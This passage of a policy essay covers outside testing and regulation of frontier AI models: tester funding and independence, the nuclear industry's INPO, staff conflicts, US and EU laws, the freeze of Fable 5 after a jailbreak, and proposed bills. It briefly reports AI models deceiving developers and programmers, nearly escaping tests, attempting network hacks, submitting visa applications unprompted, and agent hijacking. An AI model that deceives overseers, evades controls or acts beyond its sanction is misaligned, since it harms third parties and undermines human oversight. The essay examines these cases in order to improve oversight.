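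The supervisor could assign auditors at random. That would work better with ten qualified firms than with two, because two firms might agree on how strict to be, and the supervisor would struggle to ban either one. New rules could encourage more firms to enter the market. For example, the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has proposed standards that include annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

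The auditors' supervisor would need protection from politicians as well. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021 after a change of administration. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the final law left it in place.

### Nuclear inspectors who don't publish

American nuclear power companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors, who include engineers on loan from other companies, spend about two weeks at a plant watching how people work, then grade it from 1 (best) to 5. The companies' chief executives learn each other's grades in private, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

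INPO doesn't tell the public what it finds. This makes it easier for a plant's engineers to admit a near miss to someone who can help them prevent the next one. The companies also have good reason to be strict with each other, because another meltdown could turn the public against all of them.

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows the strength and the weakness of this system. INPO had criticised its management for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a letter so damning that the company's two top executives soon left. But people who lived near the plant had not known about INPO's earlier complaints.

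An anti-nuclear group sued to see INPO reports that the NRC had received. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled, in Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC, that the regulator could keep them secret because INPO had provided them voluntarily and didn't normally make them public. American AI developers that volunteer confidential information to CAISI may get similar protection.

AI developers could use an organisation like INPO, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, to share near misses, such as an agent almost escaping from a test. It wouldn't replace a public testing body, partly because AI has no equivalent of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and publishes most of their reports. Rivalry would also be a bigger problem. When INPO began, most power companies served separate areas, so they could lend each other engineers without helping a competitor.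 AI developers compete directly, and OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks watching how it trains a model.

### A levy that developers can't control

The best arrangement is probably a public body with its own legal status, funded by a compulsory levy on developers. The levy could follow Koivula and Tlaie's formula, but the government would collect it and the law would fix the rate for several years. The head would serve a single long term, as the head of the National Audit Office does, and the law would require the body to publish. The body could pay private testers, chosen by lot, to repeat some of its work.

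This would give the body enough money to compete for specialists without letting a developer choose its tester or withhold payment. A legislature could still change the law, but only in public, whereas an official can quietly tell an institute to stop publishing.

The main drawback is that such a law could take years to pass, and it might never pass in the United States. Until then, a pooled fund controlled by testers would be better than letting each developer hire its own testers, even if contributions were voluntary.

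### Staff who change sides

A secure budget doesn't stop a tester from going easy on a company where they hope to work next. The PCAOB had a worse version of this problem. It kept its lists of planned inspections secret, but from 2015 the accounting firm KPMG got them from former PCAOB employees it had hired and from a current one who wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG's staff checked and improved the files on those audits before inspectors saw them. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A tester who moved to an AI developer could do similar damage by bringing the secret test questions.

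People already move between testers and developers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives two examples. Jasmine Wang led a team at AISI before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Mikita Balesni helped found the testing organisation Apollo Research before joining OpenAI.

These moves also spread knowledge. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows where its weaknesses are likely to be, and few people outside the companies have that experience. According to Kahn, the White House replaced Collin Burns as head of CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring anyone who has worked for an AI company would exclude many of the best testers.

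Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between the body and developers, in either direction. A year's wait before joining a developer would make leaked test questions less useful, especially if the body replaced some of the questions in the meantime. The body would probably need to pay people while they waited, or many specialists would refuse to join.

Testers who come from a developer may also still own its shares, because people who leave often can't sell them immediately. If a tester held $2 million of OpenAI shares and a bad report lowered their value by 1%, the tester would lose $20,000. A harsh report on Anthropic could raise the value of the same shares, so keeping that person away from OpenAI's tests isn't enough. Testers should sell all shares in AI developers before starting. Anyone who can't should work on something that doesn't affect the scores.

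### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers also depend on people who still work for the developer. In the autumn of 2026, about five weeks after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also been involved in it.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. It also denied abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

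The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't explain what he had done wrong. He said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also denied leaking information to the press, and said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

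Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published the messages or the rules it says the researchers broke. A company must be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even if that person works on safety. But if Korbak stayed within his instructions, OpenAI punished him for helping an investigation it had invited.

Either way, the next employee who deals with an outside tester will probably be more cautious. That could harm an investigation even if the company never refuses a request. A nervous employee might answer only the exact question and leave a mistake uncorrected, such as the METR investigators' misreading of the name "PHASEONE".

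Before work begins, a public testing body and the developer should agree in writing on what the body's contacts at the company may share and who settles doubtful cases. An employee who followed those rules would have a clear defence, and so would a company that dismissed someone for breaking them. The body should also be free to speak to other staff without their managers present. It should have at least two contacts at each company, so that an investigation can continue if one is fired.

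## What can follow from a bad result?

A developer that does badly in an outside test usually has no legal duty to act. It may fix the fault quietly anyway, or a published report may embarrass it and lead it to lose customers or insurance cover. A few laws now require large developers to keep their own safety promises. The most forceful consequence is an order that takes a model away from its users. The US government issued one in June 2026, ten days after setting up a voluntary testing system.

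### A quiet fix

In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse the web for its user, and found two new security flaws. The flaws looked harmless until CAISI's staff combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents. An attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them and described the case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

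Neither publicity nor law forced OpenAI to fix the flaws. It wanted them fixed as much as CAISI did, and fixing them did not make the product worse. A private warning works less well when the fix is expensive or harms the product. For example, a developer may hesitate to make an agent more cautious if it will then finish fewer tasks. The public also learns about a fix made privately only if the developer or the tester discloses it.

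### Embarrassment, lost contracts and insurance

Publishing a result adds pressure on the developer, but how much depends on the kind of test. A high score on a hacking test can attract customers, because a company that defends networks may want the model that solved AISI's hardest cyber range. Few customers want an agent that invents people to deceive a programmer, so results about a model's conduct are more embarrassing.

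Large customers can respond to bad results through their contracts, without a new law. A bank could require its supplier to pass on the results of a hijacking test for every new version of an agent, and reserve the right to cancel if the agent does worse. A small business that buys the same agent with a credit card can't negotiate such terms.

Governments are large customers too, but the US government has mostly used its contracts for purposes other than penalising bad test results. The Department of War labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It did so because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after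 a two-week government standoff* (2026), not because Anthropic had failed a safety test. On 5 June the president directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A developer could reasonably conclude that its own restrictions put more federal business at risk than a bad test result does.

Insurers have a better reason to read test results, because they pay when something goes wrong. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer already considers inspectors' grades when it sets premiums. AI insurance is less developed. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An insurer that excludes every AI claim has no reason to charge less for a safer agent. If a public testing body published comparable results for many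 agents, insurers could start to offer cover and base prices on those results, though they would also need records of actual losses.

### What does the law require?

| Law or code | Is outside testing compulsory? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | The developer's safety framework and its reports on models |
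| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Nothing from the audits before 2028 |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Only if the European Commission decides to evaluate a model | No duty on the Commission to publish its results |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Yes for companies that signed, with exceptions | Summaries, if they are needed to deal with a serious risk |

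California's SB 53 puts most of its duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that no outsider tested the model.

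The law also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so an outside test can have indirect legal consequences. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that gives beginners serious help with biological weapons, and a public testing body then shows that its new model does so. California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the broken promise, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company above the threshold. A company that promised nothing so specific would face less risk of a penalty, so the law may encourage vague frameworks.

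SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, so the state doesn't receive a report every time such a test elicits deception. But this also means that the clearest warning a behaviour test can give about deception doesn't trigger the duty to report.

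New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A tougher version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

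The law firm Morrison Foerster calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). But a company could pass an audit of its practices and still sell a model that attacks outsiders in a tester's simulations. Buyers will also learn little from the audits if companies can keep most of the findings private.

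President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to curb states' power to regulate AI. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a presidential order can't repeal a state law by itself.

The EU's AI Act gives officials much stronger powers. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either when the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU market. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can do so just for refusing access.

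The Commission doesn't have to use these powers on every model, so routine outside testing depends on the Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the companies that signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused. The signatories agreed to evaluate their riskiest models and to have qualified outsiders evaluate them too. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator.

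The code also forbids companies from retaliating against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow rules such as responsible disclosure. This protects publication unusually well. But companies send their full reports on their models to the Commission, and the public gets at most a summary.

Britain has no comparable law. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but AISI still can't demand access to a model or delay its release.

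### How Washington switched off Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. CEPA notes that the United States and Britain had both reviewed the model before its release. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports, citing people close to the matter, that agencies in the department that later blocked Fable 5 had approved its launch.

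Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

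On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 under export controls. The order banned access from abroad and by foreigners inside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The ban covered the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including American users in the United States.

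PPC Land points out that the 2 June order on voluntary tests did not authorise compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. Lutnick therefore relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which carries criminal penalties, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm also notes that customers got no notice and Anthropic got no formal process.

The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic reported that the filter blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This is a case of a developer changing its safeguards after an outside test. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure how well the filter would stop a new one.

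It remains unclear how serious the original flaw was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic (2026) replied that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic had an interest in playing the flaw down. Amazon had a financial reason not to exaggerate it, having invested $13 billion in Anthropic, although it also sells its own AI models.

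CAISI was in a good position to settle the question. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had alarmed the administration. The public learned this from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it, rather than from CAISI.

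The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the same jailbreak worked on other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. OpenAI did come under pressure over its next models, and it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

Blocking a model can also stop people from testing it. Chatham House points out that restrictions on foreign access shut out other countries' AI safety institutes. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days.

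### What has the Super Intelligence Force asked for?

After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give the government its frontier models for testing before release. It also offered to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Such a scale would have been useful in June, when officials and the company disagreed about the severity of one.

The White House then sought promises from the whole industry. On 29 September, six companies signed a two-page accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

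- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and conduct during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The auditors' reports go to the company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

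A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force follows up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules when it adopted its charter on 15 October. The task force gave itself until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

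In December the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each must hire its external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan reports that each will also "aim" for its board committee to hold its first review by that date.

Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a date and no deadline for finishing an audit. The controls must cover "critical areas", a term nobody has defined. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

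The SI Force's formal authority comes only from the companies' signatures. Its practical influence is greater, because all six companies signed less than four months after the government gave one of them 90 minutes to cut off its customers. The government might use another old law against a company that ignores the task force.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would replace this arrangement with a law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

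| Proposal | Who tests | Who may block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

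SAFE is the only one of the three that would have government staff do the tests. They would test a model before the company used it internally as well as before release. A power to block releases wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model behind it was unreleased. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A programmer like the one Mythos 5 tried to deceive on GitHub would then have a clearer claim for any damage.

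The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Three of the models in this year's tests, Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, came out within about six months of each other.

The bills differ less clearly on publication. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the original FRONTIER Act, from July, proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. In a transparency report, the developer still describes its own results. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty in any of the three bills to publish results from outside tests.

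Any of the bills would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. SAFE has a Republican sponsor, but Trump thinks AI firms should police themselves, so his signature is doubtful. Some developers want compulsory testing, at least in principle. Two days before the export-control letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the proposal.

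### Should the tester be able to block a release?

If a tester could block a model, the developer would give the tester access on time, answer its questions and fix serious faults before launch, because a delay could cost far more than the fix. Without that power, a tester depends on others to act on its findings. When AISI and CAISI reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped the model from trying to hack a network, neither could prevent Moonshot from releasing the weights.

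The same power would make the tester's work slower and more contested. Every finding could become evidence in a court case, so lawyers would want to read each report before it was published. Developers would also lobby harder over the tests. Even the voluntary order of 2 June reportedly gave the government 30 days with a model instead of 90 because companies lobbied against the longer period.

A body also needs stronger evidence to block a model than to publish a result. Suppose the law bans agents that take unsanctioned action in more than 5% of standard test runs, and a model does so in 14 of 200, or 7%. The true rate is likely between 4.2% and 11.4%. The body could publish the rate and the range that day, and a cautious customer could act on them. But if it had to defend a ban in court, it would face the argument that the true rate might be below 5%. If the model kept misbehaving at the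 same rate, the body would need about 460 runs in total before the whole range was above the limit.

A tester that can block models may also become reluctant to publish good results. If it clears a model that later causes a disaster, critics will blame it for the release as well as for the test. Its staff would be safer from blame if they kept testing, or published nothing that sounded like approval.

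These problems are a reason to give the two jobs to different organisations. The United States partly does this for car safety, since IIHS can give a car a poor rating but only NHTSA can order a recall. A public testing body for AI would measure behaviour and publish the results, and a regulator would decide whether to act on them.

The regulator should have to answer the testing body in public. Otherwise, it could ignore an inconvenient result. American law already has a similar rule for accident investigations. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for rejecting any part of it. For AI models, the deadline could be two weeks.

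Separating testing from regulation has drawbacks. The regulator would need some technical staff of its own to understand the results. If it nearly always followed the testers, companies would come to see the testers as the decision-makers and lobby them. The separation would still help, because a company that wanted to overturn a ban would have to sue the regulator, and the testers could keep publishing during the case.

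An emergency may leave no time for a published report. The regulator could then suspend a model for a short period, such as two weeks, on the testers' private advice. To extend the suspension, it would have to publish its reasons, and the testing body would publish its results, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Under those rules, Lutnick could still have suspended Fable 5 on 12 June. But the testing body would have tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and other leading models, and published how often it worked on each. If the technique had worked as well on GPT-5.5 as on Fable 5, Lutnick would have had to suspend both, release both, or explain in public why he had treated them differently.
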